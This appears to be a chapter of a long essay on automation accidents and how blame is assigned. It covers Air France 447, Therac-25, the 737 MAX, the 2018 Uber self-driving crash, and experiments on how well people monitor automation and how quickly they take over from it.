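However, other Air France crews had the same icing problem in 2008 and 2009, and they landed and filed reports. Three Mile Island was different because an earlier crew there had made the same mistake. The Air France flights suggest that an ordinary crew could survive blocked probes, at least under some conditions. The earlier incidents may have been milder, and surviving one doesn't show that a crew handled it well. Still, anyone who argues that no pilots could have coped with Flight 447 has to explain why these crews survived.

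### An autopilot that cannot be at fault

The sequence on Flight 447 closely fits Elish's argument, described earlier, that certification leaves the pilot as the only part that can have malfunctioned. The autopilot was designed to disconnect when the speed data became unusable, and it did, so by that standard it had worked.

Elish argues that the certification did not cover whether a surprised pilot could take over from that autopilot in a storm at night. The failure came from the interaction between pilot and autopilot, which nobody had certified. US rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft.

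Elish explains well how an honest procedure can produce a lopsided result, but she overstates her case. The pitot probes had iced up, so the pilots were not the only component that failed, and the BEA put the icing first in its sequence of causes. Her evidence about the standard is also weaker than it looks. The guidance she cites is for small airplanes, which US rules call Part 23 aircraft, and different rules cover airliners such as the A330. The same reasoning may well apply to airliners, but her citation does not establish that.

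Certification also involves judging how dangerous each possible failure would be, which depends partly on how well the crew is likely to cope. Airbus had rated the loss of airspeed readings as "major". The Paris appeal court later held that this was too low, and that the next category up, "hazardous", would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft. When a rating overestimates how well pilots will cope, the error was made by people on the ground who had plenty of time. Investigators who check the ratings as well as the components may therefore find causes other than the crew's actions.

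### Who took the blame for Flight 447

When the BEA report came out in 2012, American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN's headline said that they had "failed to react swiftly", and its story mentioned only in the second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the probes. The report itself gave a sequence of causes that began with inconsistent airspeed readings, followed by "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

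The French courts took much longer, and their rulings conflicted. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It accepted that they had been careless, but found "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports.

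Prosecutors appealed, and a second trial ran from September to November 2025. On May 21, 2026, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum. Its list of faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), holds Airbus responsible for four:

- The cockpit display did not give the crew a message explaining the cause of the failure in its first seconds.
- Airbus had not introduced a new stall recovery procedure before the accident.
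- It underrated how serious the loss of airspeed readings was.
- It was slow to warn airlines about the icing.

Air France had not trained its crews properly for this situation and had made too little use of the crews' reports of earlier icing incidents. Most of these faults concern what the pilots could know or what they had learned to do. In effect, the court held the companies responsible for not giving the pilots the conditions they needed to control the aircraft.

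The court rejected the companies' argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes it as holding the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". The court was more careful in its list of faults, where it said that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. That leaves room for the pilots' actions as a more direct cause. The pilots were dead and not on trial, so the court did not have to decide how much blame they deserved. Danièle Lamy, who leads the French victims' association and lost her son in the crash, said the judgment had "rehabilitated" the pilots, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

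Both companies said they would appeal the judgment to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews questions of law. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the judgment contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Each company's fine equals a few minutes of its revenue, but the damage to its reputation may be worse.

In 2016, Elish called Flight 447 her clearest example of a moral crumple zone. Her account of the press coverage still stands, but a court has since found the manufacturer and the airline legally to blame. That ruling came 17 years after the crash, because the families and their lawyers kept pursuing the case after a dismissal and an acquittal. Relatives with less money or patience might have given up, leaving the blame on the pilots, as the 2012 headlines had.

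### Two cases in which the maker took the blame

In the Therac-25 accidents, described earlier, the public blamed the radiation machine's manufacturer almost from the start, and a *New York Times* headline used the phrase "Computer Mistake". This is surprising because the technicians, like the reactor operators and the pilots, had made mistakes that helped to set off the accidents. According to Elish, the overdoses occurred when a technician quickly typed in an incorrect series of commands.

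The other case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and again in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle of attack. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

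Boeing's safety case relied on pilots recognizing the unwanted movement and responding within about four seconds, an assumption that US guidance allowed. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had reproduced the nose-down movement, but not the stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings that a faulty sensor would also cause. A year later the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

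This is the same time-budget calculation as in the warehouse example, but with the wrong response time. A design that is safe only when people respond within four seconds is unsafe, whoever is flying, if a professional test pilot takes more than ten. Indonesian investigators also found faults in the first airline's maintenance and in its crew's performance, but after the second crash most of the public blame went to Boeing.

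### What made the difference

Elish thinks late publicity protected the Therac-25 technicians from blame, but timing does not explain the coverage of Flight 447. The BEA's report came out three years after the crash, and reporters still led with the pilots.

She also notes that the Therac-25 failed to perform as designed, while the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 mostly did what their designers intended. The 737 MAX is a counterexample, because Boeing took the blame even though MCAS did what it was designed to do with the reading it received.

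Two other differences fit all four cases better. One is whether a person or a machine took the last harmful action. The Therac-25 delivered the radiation, and MCAS pushed the nose down. At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, the automation had stopped or was working correctly, and the records show a person cutting off the water or pulling back the stick. That makes the accident easier to blame on human error, even if the person had been trained to act that way.

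The other factor is repetition. When the same machine injures patients at different clinics, or two new aircraft of the same model crash under different airlines, it becomes hard to believe that bad operators caused every accident. Three Mile Island and Flight 447 each looked like a single event because their precursors had ended harmlessly and few outsiders had heard of them. Once the Kemeny Commission and the Paris court examined those precursors, they put more of the responsibility on the companies and regulators who had known about them. All this is a guess from four cases, which differ in many other ways.

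The cases also differ in how much control the operators had. These ratings are rough, and a specialist might dispute some of them:

| Case | Time | Information | Authority | Attention and skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Enough: almost two hours | Poor: a misleading light and too many alarms | Yes | Alert, but trained to do the wrong thing |
| Flight 447 | Probably enough: about a minute and a half | Mixed: false speeds at first, later a misleading alarm | Yes | Poorly prepared |
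| Therac-25 | None before the first overdose | None: the display was false | Yes, but no reason to use it | Skill would not have helped |
| 737 MAX | Short, and less than many pilots would need | Poor: the manuals left out MCAS | Partial: pilots could switch off the motor that MCAS used | Untrained on MCAS |

Only the Therac-25 technicians had practically no control. The other operators could have prevented their accidents in the sense that a correct action was available, and at Three Mile Island it was available for a long time, but they had no realistic chance of working out what it was. That reduces the blame they deserve, by an amount that depends on what one could expect of an ordinary, properly trained person in the same position. By that standard, the reactor operators have a better excuse than the pilots of Flight 447, because earlier flight crews had faced a situation like the one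 those pilots faced.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write long reports about disasters, and people who study automation pick famous disasters. GAO subtitled its review of Three Mile Island "The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History". An accident may become famous because the operators or the machine did something astonishing. Either kind of fame would distort the sample, and nobody can tell from the famous cases alone which effect is stronger.

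Readers of a report also know the outcome, so the hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island now looks like an obvious sign of an open valve. But the shift supervisor, William Zewe, told the Commission that the pipe had often been close to 200°F before the accident because a valve leaked slightly. He also expected it to be hot after the relief valve had opened and, as he thought, closed again. He was wrong, but he was reasoning from his knowledge of the plant. Hindsight can also work in the operators' favor. Once a commission has found a memorandum that predicted the accident, readers can easily forget how many other memoranda the company had received predicting things that never happened.

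The largest gap in accident reports is the accidents that people prevented. Suppose pilots have to take over from an autopilot 10,000 times and fail ten times. Investigators will write ten reports, each describing a pilot who failed, although pilots coped 99.9 percent of the time. The operators at Davis-Besse eventually closed the right valve, and the Air France crews who met icing in 2008 and 2009 landed safely, but they appear in the record only because of later disasters. Accident reports can therefore show in useful detail how a takeover fails, but learning how often it fails requires counting the successes as well.

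Commercial flying has become much safer over the years "thanks largely to automation", as Elish wrote in Slate. Without it, pilots would have had other accidents, probably more of them. At Three Mile Island, the automatic pumps responded correctly and the operators made the mistake. Even so, it is unfair to blame a pilot for lacking a skill he had no chance to keep. An airline can be right to use the autopilot for nearly the whole flight and still owe its crews regular practice in flying by hand at 35,000 feet.

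## The 2018 Uber crash, second by second

After Three Mile Island and Flight 447, investigators had to use instruments, recordings and testimony to work out what the operators had noticed. In the 2018 Uber crash, a camera inside the car filmed the operator, so investigators could also see when she was looking at the road. The car's computers recorded how its software interpreted what was ahead.

The crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing her bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own automated driving system, and the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat as a human on the loop, employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

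### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigated for 20 months. This timeline comes from the data and video described in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Speed | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 mph | No detection yet | Looks down towards the center console |
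| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle, traveling along the next lane | Looking down |
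| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; the software recognizes an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | 43 mph | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
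| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator's steering switches off the automation | Steers left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict where she was going. It based its predictions partly on an object's earlier positions and partly on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions, so it could not use them to work out which way the object was moving. Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right, but until the last second and a half the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

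The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian for long enough to measure her movement, and it never classified Herzberg as one. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Uber did prepare its operators for them, using motorized pedestrian dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on test drives. Uber was therefore relying on its operators to handle a common hazard that its software was not designed for.

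### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g (one g is the acceleration of a falling object) or a very abrupt change in braking. When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also use that second to take over, but the car didn't signal to her that it had started. The NTSB found that the car alerted her only at the end of the second, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the alert came during it.

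If the hazard was still there after one second, the software calculated whether braking within Uber's limits would prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. The car therefore braked least in the most dangerous situations, even though a harder stop could have made the impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. The worry was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say how many of those followed sudden braking. But a company that holds back the brakes to avoid false alarms needs another safeguard for real emergencies,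 and Uber's design relied on Vasquez. The alert did not sound until the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

### What the operator was doing

About 15 minutes before the drive, the camera filmed Vasquez taking a phone out of her backpack and putting it at the bottom of the center console, out of the camera's view. According to a video-streaming service's records, her account streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The car had been on public roads for about 39 minutes when it hit Herzberg, so the show was already playing when the car left Uber's site.

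The NTSB found that while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the console, more than ten minutes in total. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, during the car's first loop of the route. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds. The final one began about 6 seconds before the impact and ended about 1 second before it.

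Uber's rules prohibited phone use while operating a car and required the operator to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake pedal. She had finished at least three weeks of training and completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB found no evidence that fatigue, drugs or alcohol had affected her, although nobody tested her blood.

Vasquez has disputed what she was looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators reported problems to Uber, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers later said she had instead been reading an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The streaming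 records can't settle this, because they show only that a program was playing. On either account she was not watching the road, but if the lawyers were right, Uber would bear more responsibility for the distraction, particularly if it expected operators to read messages while driving.

### How much time an attentive driver had

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was finishing a curve and about to emerge from under an overpass. Drivers on a curve mostly look along their own lane, so the NTSB thought even an attentive driver might not have seen her yet. It was more confident that such a driver could have seen her 3.9 seconds before impact. By then the car was on a straight section of road, 243 feet from the point of impact, and Herzberg had just entered the lane to its left.

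Police tests showed that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped before reaching Herzberg by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection. It concluded that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

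A rough calculation, separate from the NTSB's, gives a similar result. It ignores the short time that brakes take to build up to full force. At 44 mph a car covers about 64.5 feet per second, and braking at 0.92 g reduces its speed by about 29.6 feet per second every second. The stopping distance is

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet.

A driver who saw Herzberg from 243 feet away could therefore have traveled for roughly 2.7 seconds, or about 173 feet, before braking. The NTSB's figure of 1.9 seconds is lower, apparently because it subtracted the car's stopping time from the time left before impact. This method is cautious because a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. The NTSB may also have allowed some time for the brakes to reach full force.

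The same arithmetic can be applied to later moments, using the speeds the car recorded:

| Moment | Road left | Distance needed to stop at 0.92 g |
|---|---|---|
| Car enters the straight (3.9 seconds) | 243 feet | About 70 feet |
| Software recognizes the emergency (1.2 seconds) | About 73 feet | About 68 feet |
| Operator looks up (about 1 second) | About 60 feet | About 66 feet |
| Alert sounds (0.2 seconds) | About 12 feet | About 60 feet |

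When the software recognized the emergency, the car had almost exactly enough road left to stop if its brakes had reached full force instantly. Real brakes take a moment. If they had taken 0.3 seconds, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39, unless slowing down had given her time to walk clear. But Uber limited braking to 0.71 g, and at that rate the car needed nearly 90 feet to stop, which was more than it had left.

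When Vasquez looked up, she could no longer have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg, even by braking instantly. She also needed time to recognize what she was seeing and move her foot. Even if she had braked fully within half a second, which would be very fast, the car would still have been going about 30 mph when it hit. Swerving might have worked, but she had to notice Herzberg, choose a direction and turn the wheel, and she began steering only when the car was about a foot away.

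There is some uncertainty about how visible Herzberg was. Four days after the crash, at about the same time of night, one police officer stood near the road with a bicycle while another drove the Uber car towards her at 5 mph. The driver could see her from 637 feet away. Seeing her was easier than it would have been in the crash, because the driver was moving slowly and knew that someone would be there. But the distance was more than twice what an attentive driver needed, and NTSB investigators who visited the road at night also found the street lighting good enough.

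### The protections that Uber removed

Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

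Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organization that tests vehicles, repeated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

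When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had fixed the interference by moving its radars to a different frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority. It had also ended action suppression and changed the software to remember an object's past positions after reclassifying it. Uber reported that a newer version of the software, run on the data from the crash, identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking soon enough to prevent the collision.

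Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, and the other sat beside the driver with a laptop and recorded anything unusual. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez, who had started her training in the passenger's job, began working alone on October 25, less than five months before the crash.

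The second person was there to take notes, but also made it harder for the driver to watch television without anyone noticing. With one person in the car, only the camera footage could reveal this. Uber's managers told investigators that they checked the footage at random, but the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone had broken a rule. There is no evidence that anyone reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. Her record was clean, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

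Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found through these occasional checks that 18 operators had broken its phone rule. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. The company knew before the crash that some operators used their phones, but it had not checked often enough to know how many.

Uber had no safety division, no written safety plan and no dedicated safety manager for its self-driving tests. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also did the safety manager's job. Arizona required very little, and its committee overseeing self-driving vehicles met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum. One member told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation" without making people much safer.

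### Probable cause without blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures at Uber:

- It did not assess the risks of its testing adequately.
- It did not supervise its operators effectively.
- It had no adequate way of dealing with automation complacency.

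The NTSB attributed all three to Uber's poor safety culture. It also named Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. A blood test found a high level of methamphetamine, which may have impaired her judgment. Signs on the median prohibited crossing, but its decorative brick pattern looked like a path. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

The NTSB states that it "does not assign fault or blame". Its purpose is to prevent future accidents, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. It addressed most of its recommendations to regulators and Uber, and none to individual operators.

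Other people still used the NTSB's finding to discuss fault. When Vasquez was in court in 2023, NHPR reported that the board had found her inattention to be "the main cause" and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. That is a fair summary of the board's wording, but the board had not said how much responsibility each party bore, and a reader could easily mistake the order of the causes for a ranking of guilt.

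Some human-factors specialists think the NTSB chose the wrong main cause. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, argues that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis. In its report, the NTSB described how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive an ordinary one, and then named the supervisor's poor performance as the cause. The day after the NTSB adopted the report, its chairman also wrote, in testimony to a Senate committee, that drivers "are poor at monitoring automation" (Sumwalt, 2019, *Highly Automated Vehicles*).

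This objection applies to the NTSB's comparison with an "attentive driver". A fairer comparison might be with an ordinary operator who has watched the same software drive the same route 73 times. Such a person might well notice a pedestrian later than an ordinary driver would. But this comparison is less favorable to Vasquez than it first appears, because she didn't look at the road until all of the 1.9 seconds had passed, which is different from watching the road and responding slowly.

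### The criminal case

The first official to discuss fault in public, Tempe police chief Sylvia Moir, defended both Uber and Vasquez. The day after the crash, she told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that Uber was probably not at fault. Jenkins (2018) reported in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault* that she thought the video might shift the blame to Herzberg. Moir said the collision would have been hard to avoid whether a human or a computer was driving, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". According to ClickOnDetroit, she also said the driver apparently could not have done much.

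Herzberg appears in the video only about two seconds before the impact, but this is misleading because the NTSB found that the road was considerably brighter than the recording suggests. Moir made her remarks before the gaze data and streaming records were public. She excused the operator because she thought nobody could have reacted in time, which reversed the pattern Elish describes.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. Fortune (2018) pointed out that this avoided a civil case that might have set a precedent about who is liable when an autonomous car kills someone.

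The criminal investigation took much longer. The prosecutor's office for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. On March 4, 2019, Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk, returned the case. In her letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but did not explain why. She recommended that an expert analyze the video to determine what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen that night".

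Polk's letter came eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture. Her decision removed the conflict of interest, since Maricopa County no longer had to consider charging a company it had worked with. After that, the main question was what Vasquez should have done.

Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020 (Houck, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). On July 28, 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

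NHPR quotes the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, as saying at the hearing that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame. He said Uber had made a crash a question of when, "not a question of if", by putting her in the car without a second employee. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury weighed these arguments or decided which phone she had been looking at.

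### Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone

Vasquez had no chance of preventing the crash in the last second, but she did have one earlier in the drive. She had a clear view of the road, full authority to brake, steer or switch the system off, and enough time to act if she was looking. She was not paying attention because she was looking at something else, most likely a show that was already playing when the car left Uber's site. Her case closely matches that of the monitor with the phone, discussed earlier, and she too could foresee that she might miss a hazard.

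This makes her a poor example of Elish's concept in its strict form. She could have prevented the accident by doing the main part of her job, so she did not have "limited control" in the sense that the Therac-25 technicians did. Houck asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly when an autonomous car puts other people in danger, and quotes a Ford engineer, Jim McBride, who said that asking drivers to intervene instantly was "not a fair proposition". This would be a good defense if Uber had let her relax until an alarm sounded. But Uber had told her to watch the road the whole time, and if she had, she would have had several seconds to respond.

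A more defensible claim is that her lapse was predictable and Uber did not guard against it. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that the crash "was predictable and avoidable". He thought Uber had become complacent too. The tests were going well, so the company decided it could do without the second person, much as an operator who has seen 73 uneventful trips may decide she can look away.

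Complacency, the NTSB's explanation, probably accounts for only part of her behavior. It can explain why watching a show felt safe to her. It fits less well with her setting up a phone before the drive began, and the NTSB itself described her 26.5-second look as deliberate. Even so, Uber could expect some operators to make that choice, because it had already caught 18 of them.

How much this excuses Vasquez depends, as with the warehouse supervisors, on how many of her colleagues did the same. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. If all 18 had worked there, they would be about 7 percent of that staff, and her excuse would be weak. But the true number could be far higher, because managers rarely checked, although Uber had the footage to find out.

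Uber could have guarded against the lapse without much difficulty. After the crash, it went back to two people in each car, lowered its top test speed to 25 mph and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. If Uber had installed that system earlier, the chime would have sounded when Vasquez looked away for 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the car reached Herzberg. A supervisor watching for such reports could have called her and told her to stop the car.

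## Experiments on whether people can monitor automation and take over in time

The records of the Uber crash show what one operator did on one night. Psychologists study how people in general cope with the same job by giving volunteers an automated system to supervise, making it fail, and measuring who notices and how soon.

### The tasks that automation leaves over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial plants, explained why overseeing automation might be so hard. She pointed out that designers who think operators are unreliable will automate everything they can, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Usually those tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

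Operators need practice to take over well, and automation deprives them of it. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new operating level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched for months may have become a beginner again. If the plant then behaves oddly, he can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or he misjudged his last adjustment. The plant is also harder to control when he has to take over than when it is running normally.

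An operator who has to take over also doesn't know enough about what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators don't get that time in an emergency. When the captain of Air France Flight 447 returned to the cockpit, the aircraft was already falling at 10,000 feet a minute.

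It is ironic for a company to install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. He can't check them as fast as the computer makes them, so at best he can judge whether the results look acceptable. Making him write down readings every hour doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

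Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies, so her paper identifies what could go wrong but not how often it does. Later simulator tests of airline pilots supported part of her argument. Even pilots who rarely practised could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. The ability to work out what is happening may therefore fade sooner than the ability to handle the controls.

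### Watching for something that rarely happens

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, ran the classic experiments on monitoring to find out why wartime radar operators missed signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps, and were asked to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. "Impossible" is too strong, since Mackworth's volunteers got worse at noticing the double steps but still noticed some.

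Most operators also have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand. An automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and participants had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

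After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation changed in reliability. This was the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. But because the experiment compared constant with changing reliability, it does not show that people pay less attention to a better machine. They may stop checking any machine once they think they know how it behaves, even if it is consistently mediocre.

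When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently with either kind of automation. This result is encouraging for employers who give supervisors no other task, but those supervisors' minds can still wander.

Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, measured how often pilots' thoughts drift from the task at hand. They had 18 airline pilots, who averaged about 11,000 flight hours, fly an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a Boeing 747 simulator. Every two minutes an experimenter asked whether the pilots were thinking about the task at hand, something else to do with the flight, or something unrelated, such as dinner.

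The pilots' minds wandered most when a sudden failure would have been most surprising. When the flight was going to plan, 21 percent of their answers were "unrelated", compared with 7 percent when they were missing a required altitude or speed. When they were not operating the automation's controls, 25 percent were "unrelated".

Pilots' minds did not wander more with more automation. They gave "unrelated" answers 18 percent of the time with the more automated setting and 21 percent with the less automated one, and they spent much more time thinking ahead with the more automated setting. This comparison is weak, because the pilots chose the setting themselves and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the less automated one. In a later study by the same researchers, described by UC Santa Barbara, pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to 50 percent of the time and missed 25 percent of the items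 they were supposed to monitor. They also missed things because they were doing other parts of their job, such as talking to air traffic control and setting up the aircraft's systems.

### How long drivers take to respond

After noticing a failure, a person must still act to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between a warning or critical event and the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The mean of 520 average takeover times, from different groups and conditions, was 2.72 seconds.

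Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, mostly because the drivers' tasks differed widely between studies. In one study, drivers only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds. In another, the car gave them a 60-second countdown, and they took nearly 20 seconds because there was no hurry.

To isolate causes, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

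| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| A warning instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A warning by sound or vibration instead of a visual one only | 1.41 seconds faster |
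| The second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of warning come from five or fewer studies each.

Drivers who have more time to take over respond more slowly because they check their mirrors and settle into position before they take the wheel, as a careful driver should. A quick response can be a panicked one, and several studies found that drivers with little time responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

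Holding a device slows drivers' takeovers far more than looking at a mounted screen does. One reason is that moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the warning. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if they might have to take over urgently.

An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ninety drivers out of a hundred take over in 2 seconds and ten take 9 seconds. The average is 2.7 seconds, close to the figure in the meta-analysis, but if the car gave everyone 7 seconds, ten drivers would take over too late. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that real takeover times are skewed in this direction. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025)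 adds that takeover times can differ between people even when they are doing the same thing before the warning.

Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this is too short for many of them, and found that studies recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that allowed the calculation, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to respond, and the recommended time budget included another 6 seconds. Drivers need the extra time because touching the brake is only the first step in avoiding a crash. But if the warning comes much earlier, a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that cars should predict how long each driver will need and adjust the warning, though such predictions are still at an early stage.

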